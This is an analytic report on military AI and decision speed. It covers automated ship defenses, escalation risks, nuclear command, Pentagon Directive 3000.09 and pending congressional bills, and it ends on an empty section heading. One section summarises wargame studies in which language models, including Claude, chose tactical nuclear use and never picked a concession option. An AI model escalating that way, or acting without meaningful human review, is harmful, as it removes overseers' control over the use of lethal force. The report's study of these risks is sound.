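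A rough calculation suggests that people may now have less time to think about each target. By the Army's figures, its 20-person cell matched the work of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000 people. Cukor estimated that staff once spent 3 percent of their time on analysis. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its analysis took the equivalent of about 60 people working full time. Even if software did all the gathering, the 20 soldiers would have only about a third as much time to think about each target. The comparison is crude because Cukor was not describing that cell specifically, and the software now does some of the analysis too. But adding 40 people would restore the earlier amount of thinking time, and the cell would still be only about 3 percent of its 2003 size.

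## The case for letting machines decide in the fastest fights

Extra staff give a headquarters more time to think only if the fight lasts long enough for people to deliberate. Suppose a warship's radar stands 15 meters above the water, and eight missiles approach 5 meters above the waves at 900 meters a second. The curve of the earth hides them until they are about 25 kilometers away, which leaves 28 seconds before impact. An interceptor of the same speed has to launch within about 23 seconds of the missiles' appearance to meet one at least 2 kilometers from the ship. An officer who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve only four interceptors in time, too few for eight missiles. A second officer would be enough for this raid, but not for a raid of 16.

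A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, "the cycle runs at human speed", however quickly software handles the other steps. An adversary who removes the person has no such limit. The argument applies to cases where the attack moves so much faster than the defense that the difference in speed decides the outcome. The article would keep people in planning, intelligence and logistics.

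The article also accepts much of the worry about human judgment but draws a different conclusion from it. If reviewers can't really check what the software recommends, their approval adds delay without adding safety. A military should then either slow or narrow the system until they can check it, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls for that. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, goes further and predicts that whatever modest advantages people have in decision-making will disappear at machine speed. It also predicts that overloaded people will bundle decisions together. The officer on the warship could do this by approving all eight shots at once, but could have made that one judgment an hour earlier, without the rush.

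### What the crew decides beforehand

Navies have worked this way for decades. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is a single automated system "from detection to kill", according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, and its radar can track more than 100 targets. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, the radar detects a threat, computers merge the data from several sensors into one track, and operators select a weapon. In its more automatic settings, the system can also select the weapon itself.

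The crew decides beforehand what the system will react to and how. Crews enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to "adjust and select automated system reactions", in the words of *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals. A hypothetical rule might have the system fire two interceptors at anything that comes within 20 kilometers, heads for the ship at more than 250 meters a second, flies below 100 meters and sends no friendly identification signal. Airliners do not fly like that, so a captain can judge in advance whether to fire on everything that fits the rule. The captain also decides when to switch the rule on, and might keep it off in a crowded strait in peacetime and on during an attack.

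Militaries have automated some defensive weapons without modern AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has automatically defended ships at close range for decades, and Israel's Iron Dome has a fully autonomous defensive mode, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. The Army's Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, which keeps the operator in the loop, or in an automatic one. According to CNAS (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system.

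Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three kinds of control. With a person "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", it carries on unless the person stops it, and with a person "out of the loop", nobody can step in while it works. A crew watching an automatic defense is "on the loop". The protection the crew gives depends on how quickly they can notice a fault and stop the weapon, compared with how fast it fires.

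If a faulty battery fires every four seconds and its crew needs 20 seconds to understand the problem and stop it, it will fire five wrong shots. Identical software tends to have identical faults, so ten ships running it could fire 50. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot might fire only one or two before somebody objects. Scharre concludes that machines may well make fewer mistakes than people under normal conditions, but that their mistakes can be much larger.

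Such mistakes also harm the war effort. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, according to Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026). That left forces with less protection than a slower system would have given them.

### From the OODA loop to "predict-act"

White, the Army War College writer who proposed preset confidence thresholds, thinks automatic defenses are an early case of a wider shrinking of the OODA loop. White's account, published in November 2026, describes three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into "recognition", as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, the software begins to anticipate opponents' moves. White's example is the X-62A, a test aircraft that flew under AI control against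 human pilots and positioned itself for maneuvers they had not yet made. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into one prediction, which triggers the action if it passes the threshold.

White calls the result a vector, an arrow from prediction to action that replaces a self-correcting loop. A predict-act force tries to forecast the enemy's move and prevent it rather than outpace the enemy, and it may do so without understanding why the enemy would make that move. White expects commanders to spend less time choosing among options and more time setting the conditions under which a machine will act. White thinks the military is already moving this way, partly without noticing, and offers the account as a warning as much as a proposal.

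The account is persuasive about air defense but much less so about anything larger, because it uses "predict" for two different tasks. Phalanx predicts where an object will be in half a second, and physics allows only a few possibilities. Predicting that an enemy brigade will attack at dawn means predicting a choice, which the enemy commander can change, perhaps because of something the predictor did. Success at predicting an object's path is therefore hardly evidence that a machine can predict a commander's decisions.

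Testers can check a system's accuracy more easily in missile defense than in an unclear crisis, where White demands near-certainty. To be 95 percent sure that a system errs less than once in 1,000 times, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A navy can simulate that many missile attacks and compare some of them with live firings. There are no records of 3,000 crises between the United States and China to test against, so a score of 99.9 percent for crisis decisions would mostly reflect the designers' assumptions.

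### Where the class ends

Defending ships against missiles is the clearest case for automatic fire because the crew has almost no time to react, the target behaves like nothing else, few civilians are nearby, and the captain can write the firing rule in advance. Other fights share only some of these features.

Drone swarms put defenders under time pressure. CNAS expects massive swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond, so that defenders automate, attackers automate further, and people have to trust systems they can no longer supervise. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that both sides in the Iran war were using cheap, semi-autonomous attack drones in the thousands. A mistake may also do little harm, since an interceptor that hits the wrong drone usually kills nobody. But small drones are harder to identify than missiles, police forces, farmers and news crews fly them too,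 and shells fired at one over a town could land in the town. A rule that lets machines fire on drones could therefore be sensible around a desert base but reckless around an airport.

In cyber defense, the data strongly support automation. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI has also automated attacks. The Modern War Institute describes an intrusion in which people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. An attacker may therefore get in while a patch waits overnight for a reviewer.

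The article would separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and most cyber defense is reversible. If software wrongly cuts off a server or installs a bad patch, someone can usually undo it later, though losing that server for an hour may matter in a battle. Attacks on another country's network are different because they can spread beyond their target. The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, does not cover cyber capabilities.

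The argument is weakest for offensive strikes, because the attacker usually chooses the time. Even in the hunt for mobile launchers, a two-minute process did nearly as well as a 20-second one. If a person uses most of those two minutes, the attacker misses some launchers but rarely loses the battle. As a former Pentagon official noted in War on the Rocks, offensive weapons in Ukraine have gained autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, rather than to speed up decisions. When a pilot picks out a tank and the drone's software flies the last few hundred meters, a person has still chosen the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that an algorithm trained in one environment can give wrong answers with high confidence in another. An attack takes the weapon into the enemy's environment, whereas a defender has at least chosen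 where to put the battery.

### When two fast forces meet

The most serious objection is that two automated forces could start or enlarge a war before any leader noticed. White compares this with May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive a US stock market crash that erased about a trillion dollars in minutes. In White's scenario, a faulty sensor or a planted signal produces a confident but wrong prediction on one side. That prediction triggers an attack, which then triggers the other side's software.

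Automatic replies can make a small error grow. If each side's software answers every strike with 1.5 strikes on average, and each reply takes 30 seconds, one accidental strike leads to about 58 strikes in the tenth reply, five minutes later. If the average answer is half a strike, the same accident produces about one more strike in all and the exchange dies out. The size of the automatic response determines whether the exchange escalates, and if it does, the speed of the replies determines how soon leaders lose control.

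Automatic defenses alone can't produce this spiral, because two ships that fire only at incoming missiles can face each other for a year without firing. The danger begins when an automatic response hits the other side's people or launchers, or when a defensive system shoots down a crewed aircraft that was only passing.

Stock markets also had protections that hostile militaries lack. In 2010 a futures exchange paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later canceled thousands of the most extreme trades. Militaries have no exchange above them that can pause the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike. But missiles take minutes or hours to arrive and forces run out of them, so a war would probably spread more slowly than a crash.

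### Nuclear command

The stakes are highest where fast conventional systems connect to nuclear ones. The Pentagon's 2022 JADC2 strategy summary lists integrating nuclear command and control with JADC2 as one of five lines of effort. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. But China might attack a shared network to slow American ships and aircraft, and Washington might read the attack as an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

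Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, presents arguments on both sides. A country that fears losing a conventional war in hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning, before its leaders can be killed. Warning software would have to learn from simulated attacks because there is no data from real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction, but an officer who trusted the software more might not have done so.

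Horowitz notes that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so neither has much reason to automate a launch. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think, as advocates argue. Horowitz expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to take fewer risks with AI, but he says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

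### What the wargames found

In a 2020 RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. This complicates proposals to set thresholds for machine action according to the stakes, because an opponent may see a lower threshold as a threat. However, these findings come from one exploratory game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens after an automated weapon goes wrong. The study divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams, which advised a president during a standoff near Taiwan. Each team was told that a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and a well or poorly trained crew, and then set the rules for its use. The weapon then killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams chose a response. China's posture after the incident changed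 what they chose. Accuracy and training had no statistically clear effect, though there were signs of one for accuracy. With about five teams for each combination, the game could have missed a fairly large effect. It also gave people time to talk, which a real exchange between machines might not.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most discussed recent study, uses language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

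Every game included nuclear threats by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight concession options. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

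The accidents bear most directly on White's fear, and they suggest that an error is most dangerous when both sides are already near the limit. The rest of the study is weaker evidence about speed than it seems. Payne's deadlines were final turns, after which a losing side had lost for good, and the models did not have to answer in seconds. Payne also cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Newer models have since overtaken all three in the study.

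League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players manage a border crisis between nuclear states. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference explains their result. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suspect in War on the Rocks that AI escalation comes from the models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

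If League and Dawson are right, the instructions a commander gives a system may matter as much as its confidence threshold. The same software could behave very differently when told to "protect the ship" than when told to "win the dispute." The setup also mattered in an earlier exercise, a December 2023 Taiwan game in which the AI's advice was more reactive and defensive than the human team's, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The argument needs a test in which two automated forces fight each other at real machine speed, and none of these games provided one.

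### Limits set in advance

White's main safeguard is to make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty. A system that can't identify what its sensors detect would move to a defensive posture or a "silent standby" and alert a commander. In the example of the two forces, this lowers the average response from 1.5 strikes toward zero. It also gives an enemy a reason to jam the force's sensors, because the force would pause whenever they disagreed. Shooting down incoming missiles should probably be exempt from this rule.

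The exemption would also help with thresholds that vary with the stakes. A surprise attack would come during an unclear crisis, when White's threshold is highest. A commander could reduce this problem by tying the threshold to the weapon's range as well as to the political situation. Interceptors that can only hit targets close to the ship could keep a low threshold throughout the crisis, while weapons that can strike the other side's territory could wait for a person to decide.

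White also wants commanders to set up teams that try to fool their own systems before an enemy does. This is the most useful of the proposals because it would produce evidence about how the software behaves under deception, which ordinary accuracy tests do not. The teams can test only the tricks they think of, so they would need to keep working after the system enters service.

One side can take all of these measures alone, but an escalatory spiral involves two sides. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. It could not stop an exchange that lasts five minutes, but it might help an admiral recognize a malfunction on the other side, as long as the admiral chooses the reply rather than a preset threshold triggering it.

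## The official answer that machines inform and humans decide

Pentagon officials say they can speed up decisions without giving up human judgment. In their account, AI speeds up sensing and sorting, while a commander still approves the use of force and is bound by the law of war as before. People lose no thinking time, they say, because the hours saved were previously spent collecting and copying data. The 2022 JADC2 strategy summary, which refers to the "human elements of decision-making", divides the work between people and machines in much the same way.

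Officials kept to this answer during the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Cooper confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and promised that people would always make the final decisions. The most exact official account is a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's AI chief made in June, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI chief stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

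That is one target every 2 minutes and 53 seconds, day and night. Twelve officers on duty at all times could have spent about 35 minutes on each target, while a single officer would have had less than three. The declaration supports the claim that AI saves time, but without the number of approvers, it can't show that people still had time to judge.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main written rule behind the official answer is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued on January 25, 2023. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Because this requirement covers design, a weapon can meet it even when the people using it exercise little judgment. Other paragraphs cover conduct, requiring anyone who authorizes, directs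 or operates such a weapon to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate." Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity, which dates from 2012. But the ambiguity is useful. The directive doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop," and a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would forbid weapons that the directive permits. An Aegis ship in automatic mode would break such a rule even though its captain had chosen the firing criteria, place and time. The word "levels" leaves room for judgment exercised well before the shot. The Pentagon can set the stricter standard when it wants to, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2022.

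According to CNAS (2023), the wording had also been a central part of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant.

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. If an officer glances at a column of 20 tanks for three seconds and fires 20 missiles at it, the attack is semi-autonomous. If another officer studies a valley for an hour, then fires a missile to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds there in the next 30 minutes, that missile is an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's most senior officials may have to approve it before use. The distinction is a sensible way to keep weapons from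 selecting their own targets, but it doesn't measure how carefully the officer considered the attack.

The department sets more specific requirements for the machine than for the person. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Its controls must be understandable to a trained operator, show what the system is doing, and include a clear way to switch it off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, and it doesn't require commanders to avoid all risk by never firing.

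### Which weapons need approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, it must be approved by the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. At the second review, they also want proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military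 need.

All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. In 2023 the department added a similar exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. On an ordinary reading, the limit to equipment would still allow these weapons to fire at a truck with a driver inside.

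Under the directive, a weapon is "supervised" if its operators can end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Around a desert base, the faulty battery that fires five wrong shots before its crew can stop it would hit stray drones. That damage might be acceptable, and the battery would then count as supervised. Near an airport the damage would be unacceptable, so the same battery with the same crew would need senior approval.

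The exemptions suit older defenses that follow written rules. Newer AI systems learn from data instead, and Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about proposals to extend their use from air defense to cities and ground operations. The senior review would apply to most of those uses, because the weapon would no longer be defending a base or vehicle.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the original directive, that no weapon had yet needed one. In August 2023 an official said the department had begun implementing the new process but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on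 Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Which version is in force

The January 2023 text still appears to be in force in December 2026. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum requiring the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) put the deadline at 90 days, which would have been September 3. No new version seems to be public, so the department may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it.

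The 2023 edition of the directive changed fairly little. An official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to a Pentagon news report. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that one purpose was to incorporate the department's AI policies. He added that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", Breaking Defense reported. He was right. The Phalanx gun is autonomous without modern AI, while Maven uses a great deal of AI but is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

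The larger changes came in 2026. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January AI strategy led to a policy that AI companies must allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that the January memo had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. That probably overstates the change, because a strategy can leave out a rule without repealing it, and the president would hardly have ordered a rewrite of the directive in June if the requirement had lapsed in January. Program managers can still infer from the omission what their superiors care about.

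A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He framed these as risks to American troops and their allies, a shrewd choice since Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the rewrite the pivotal near-term task in the president's memorandum. It also listed an order for common testing standards for high-security AI systems, so the memorandum does more than loosen the rules.

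### Software that only recommends

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This may exempt Maven, which is software that handles most of the kill chain but relies on an aircraft to carry the bomb. A lawyer might argue that Maven and the bomb together make up one weapon, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cuing targets to operators and ranking the ones they have selected. Even then, the combination would be semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The testing and interface rules would apply, but it wouldn't need senior review. Either way, the strictest checks don't apply to the software that does most to speed up JADC2's kill chain.

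The members of Congress who know the directive best seem to read it this way. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to find out how an AI system reached its plan.

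Some rules do cover advisory software. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for all the department's AI.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data |
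| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within them |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off |

These principles would have helped the officer on the destroyer who had to approve a strike on a boat without knowing where the matching radio signal came from. If the developers had taken traceability seriously, she could have looked up the source. However, while officials must verify that a weapon fits the principles when it goes through senior review, the directive requires no such check for a program that only gives advice.

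The law of war and the rules of engagement also bind whoever approves a strike, with or without AI. Targeting doctrine may impose further duties. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian tabloid's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes revised US doctrine that gives AI a larger role in choosing targets, but the article is a poor source for details such as any new duties.

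### What approval involves, and who checks

None of the public rules specifies how long an approver must spend on a target, what evidence the approver must see, or how many targets one person may handle. Just Security raises the same problem about the bills now before Congress. It asks whether operators who have to validate hundreds of recommendations in a short time can exercise independent judgment, and whether their control is meaningful if they look only at the final output and not at the data and assumptions behind it.

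These gaps make it harder to rely on the official point that the law hasn't changed. Before striking a building, a commander must decide whether it is a military target, take feasible precautions, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Suppose the software has labeled the building a headquarters and estimated that three civilians are inside. The commander applies the law correctly to those facts and approves the strike. If 30 civilians are actually inside, the commander may have acted lawfully on the information available, but that does not make the civilians any safer. Commanders have always depended on staff for such facts, but they could question the officer who made the estimate.

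The opposite can also happen, since software that tracks who comes and goes might count people more accurately than a tired analyst. AI might then improve compliance with the law while people did less of the judging. Officials would have a stronger case if they published comparisons of software and analysts, but their public statements focus on speed and who gives the final order.

Checking strikes for mistakes has also become harder. In 2018 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a center for protecting civilians that would develop training and doctrine. The Trump administration has tried to close it but needs Congress to change the law first, according to an unnamed defense official cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Just Security reports that resources for the wider effort to reduce civilian harm have fallen drastically since early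 2025, though the policies remain officially in place. With fewer people to investigate strikes, the military will find fewer mistakes, whether a machine or a person made them.

### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

Congress took up these doubts on September 16, 2026, in the aftermath of a war in which a strike had hit a school in Minab, Iran. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the program. James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, hosted five witnesses:

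- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Oliverio reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. In June, Brown's organization, Human Rights Watch, had prepared a briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which drew on its research into autonomous weapons and Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza. None of the five came from the Pentagon, so nobody was there to defend the official answer or supply the numbers needed to test it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials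 about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

Senators had meanwhile introduced several bills in May and June, each taking a different view of what human control requires. Just Security compares the bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgment each one needs |
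| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | Names an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, with a waiver |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or odd outputs to a person for extra review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires training in the weapon's operational context and records of targeting decisions |
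| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Studies how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel |

Slotkin's waiver would apply only if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person doing a similar job. Maven would have failed this test in early trials, when it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its score fell to 30 percent in snow. Current software is probably much better.

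Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to helping the officer on the destroyer. It would require systems to show operators, in or near real time, how good and complete the underlying data is. The military would have to keep records of the target data, the software's logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for someone to review the attack afterward. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operator could not pick new targets on its own.

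The bill has two weak points. It covers only "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets, so the Pentagon could still argue that a program like Maven is not part of a weapon. And the accountable commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system, who may be a general thousands of miles away. That officer must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which nobody could do separately for 1,000 targets a day. Because the bill allows one commander to be accountable for a whole class of engagements, the general would probably approve categories in advance, as the Pentagon already proposes to do with pre-approved authorities.

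Schiff would also hold the military to the 2020 ethical principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, and require the department to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. This would guard against the present administration changing the principles without public notice.

The Senate's annual defense bill, as it stood in the summer, borrowed from several of these proposals. It would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" over autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, including the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force. That definition fits a missile battery better than a planning tool, which only makes recommendations and has no use of force to terminate. A more useful provision would train people to question and override the software's output. The bill would also set two tiers of risk with different levels of human judgment,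 collect reports of failures, and ban lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, with no waiver.

Negotiators from both chambers must then agree on one text, which usually passes in December or January, and they could drop any of these provisions. None of these provisions, in either chamber's version, limits how quickly one person may approve targets.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

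Companies that supply military AI can also limit its use. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27 Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The department soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". Arms Control Today described the measures against Anthropic as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

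The dispute has less to do with decision-support software than its publicity might suggest. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic objected to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. That objection would not cover a model that ranked 500 targets for an officer to approve in an afternoon. According to Just Security, the Wall Street Journal had reported that same month that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. So even if Anthropic had won, commanders could still have approved AI recommendations too quickly to judge them.

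It also showed that the two sides can mean different things by "autonomous". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats this disagreement as a critical gap and wants the department to update its definitions. Under the directive, a drone that flies itself the last few hundred meters to a tank its pilot has picked is semi-autonomous. A supplier worried that the software could lose the tank and hit something else might classify the drone differently.

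The Pentagon's position has merit, because an elected government should decide how its forces fight and a commander needs to know that a tool will not refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law already forbids. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The law of war still forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Beyond that, the directive is the main specific limit, and the department can waive or rewrite it without asking Congress.

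### Whether one rule could fit every mission

Officials have a strong reason to leave "appropriate" undefined, because the right amount of review varies widely. If every shot required one minute of human review, the warship with 28 seconds to stop eight missiles could not fire in time. A minute would be far too short for a planned strike on an apartment block, when the staff has days to prepare. Kallenborn made a similar point by asking how the risks of a submarine-hunting drone compare with those of a giant swarm or an armed robot dog.

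Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make the argument more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They survey military systems, from software for reading satellite images to swarms and logistics tools, and conclude that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They want lawmakers to regulate particular systems and uses instead of "AI". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that procedures designed for fighting insurgents would work in a war with China, because the pace and scale would be so different. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, thinks AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but expects Congress to struggle to loosen the rules as fast as the software improves.

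These objections are reasons not to set a single limit for every mission, but limits could still vary by mission. The ship's captain already sets precise firing limits to suit the waters the ship is in. A commander planning strikes could similarly limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, with a lower limit in a city than in a desert. In an emergency, the commander could raise the limit and sign for the change. The limits could stay secret, as firing rules often do, and inspectors with clearances could check whether the staff had kept to them.

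Such a limit might require very few people. At five minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours, which four officers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. With eight-hour shifts, that comes to 12 officers. Mobile launchers would need a separate and much shorter limit, and because targets come in bursts, a headquarters would need more people than the average suggests. Five minutes may also be too little for a building with families in it. But even at 20 minutes per target, the review would occupy 14 officers at a time, in a war that employed tens of thousands of people.

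## Does AI shorten the decision? Sensor-to-shooter times and planning trials

If AI has shortened the other steps, a commander can spend more time on each target. The evidence that it has comes mainly from two series of trials. In the Army's Project Convergence, soldiers used new software and networks to pass targets from sensors to guns. In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, programmers built planning tools and compared them with crews working unaided. Officials reported large gains in speed from both, and the Army also says a targeting cell now needs far fewer people. The software probably was much faster at the steps that were timed. It is harder to tell how much sooner a commander could act on a sound decision, because the timing usually ended before anyone had checked the answer or a weapon had landed.

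### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

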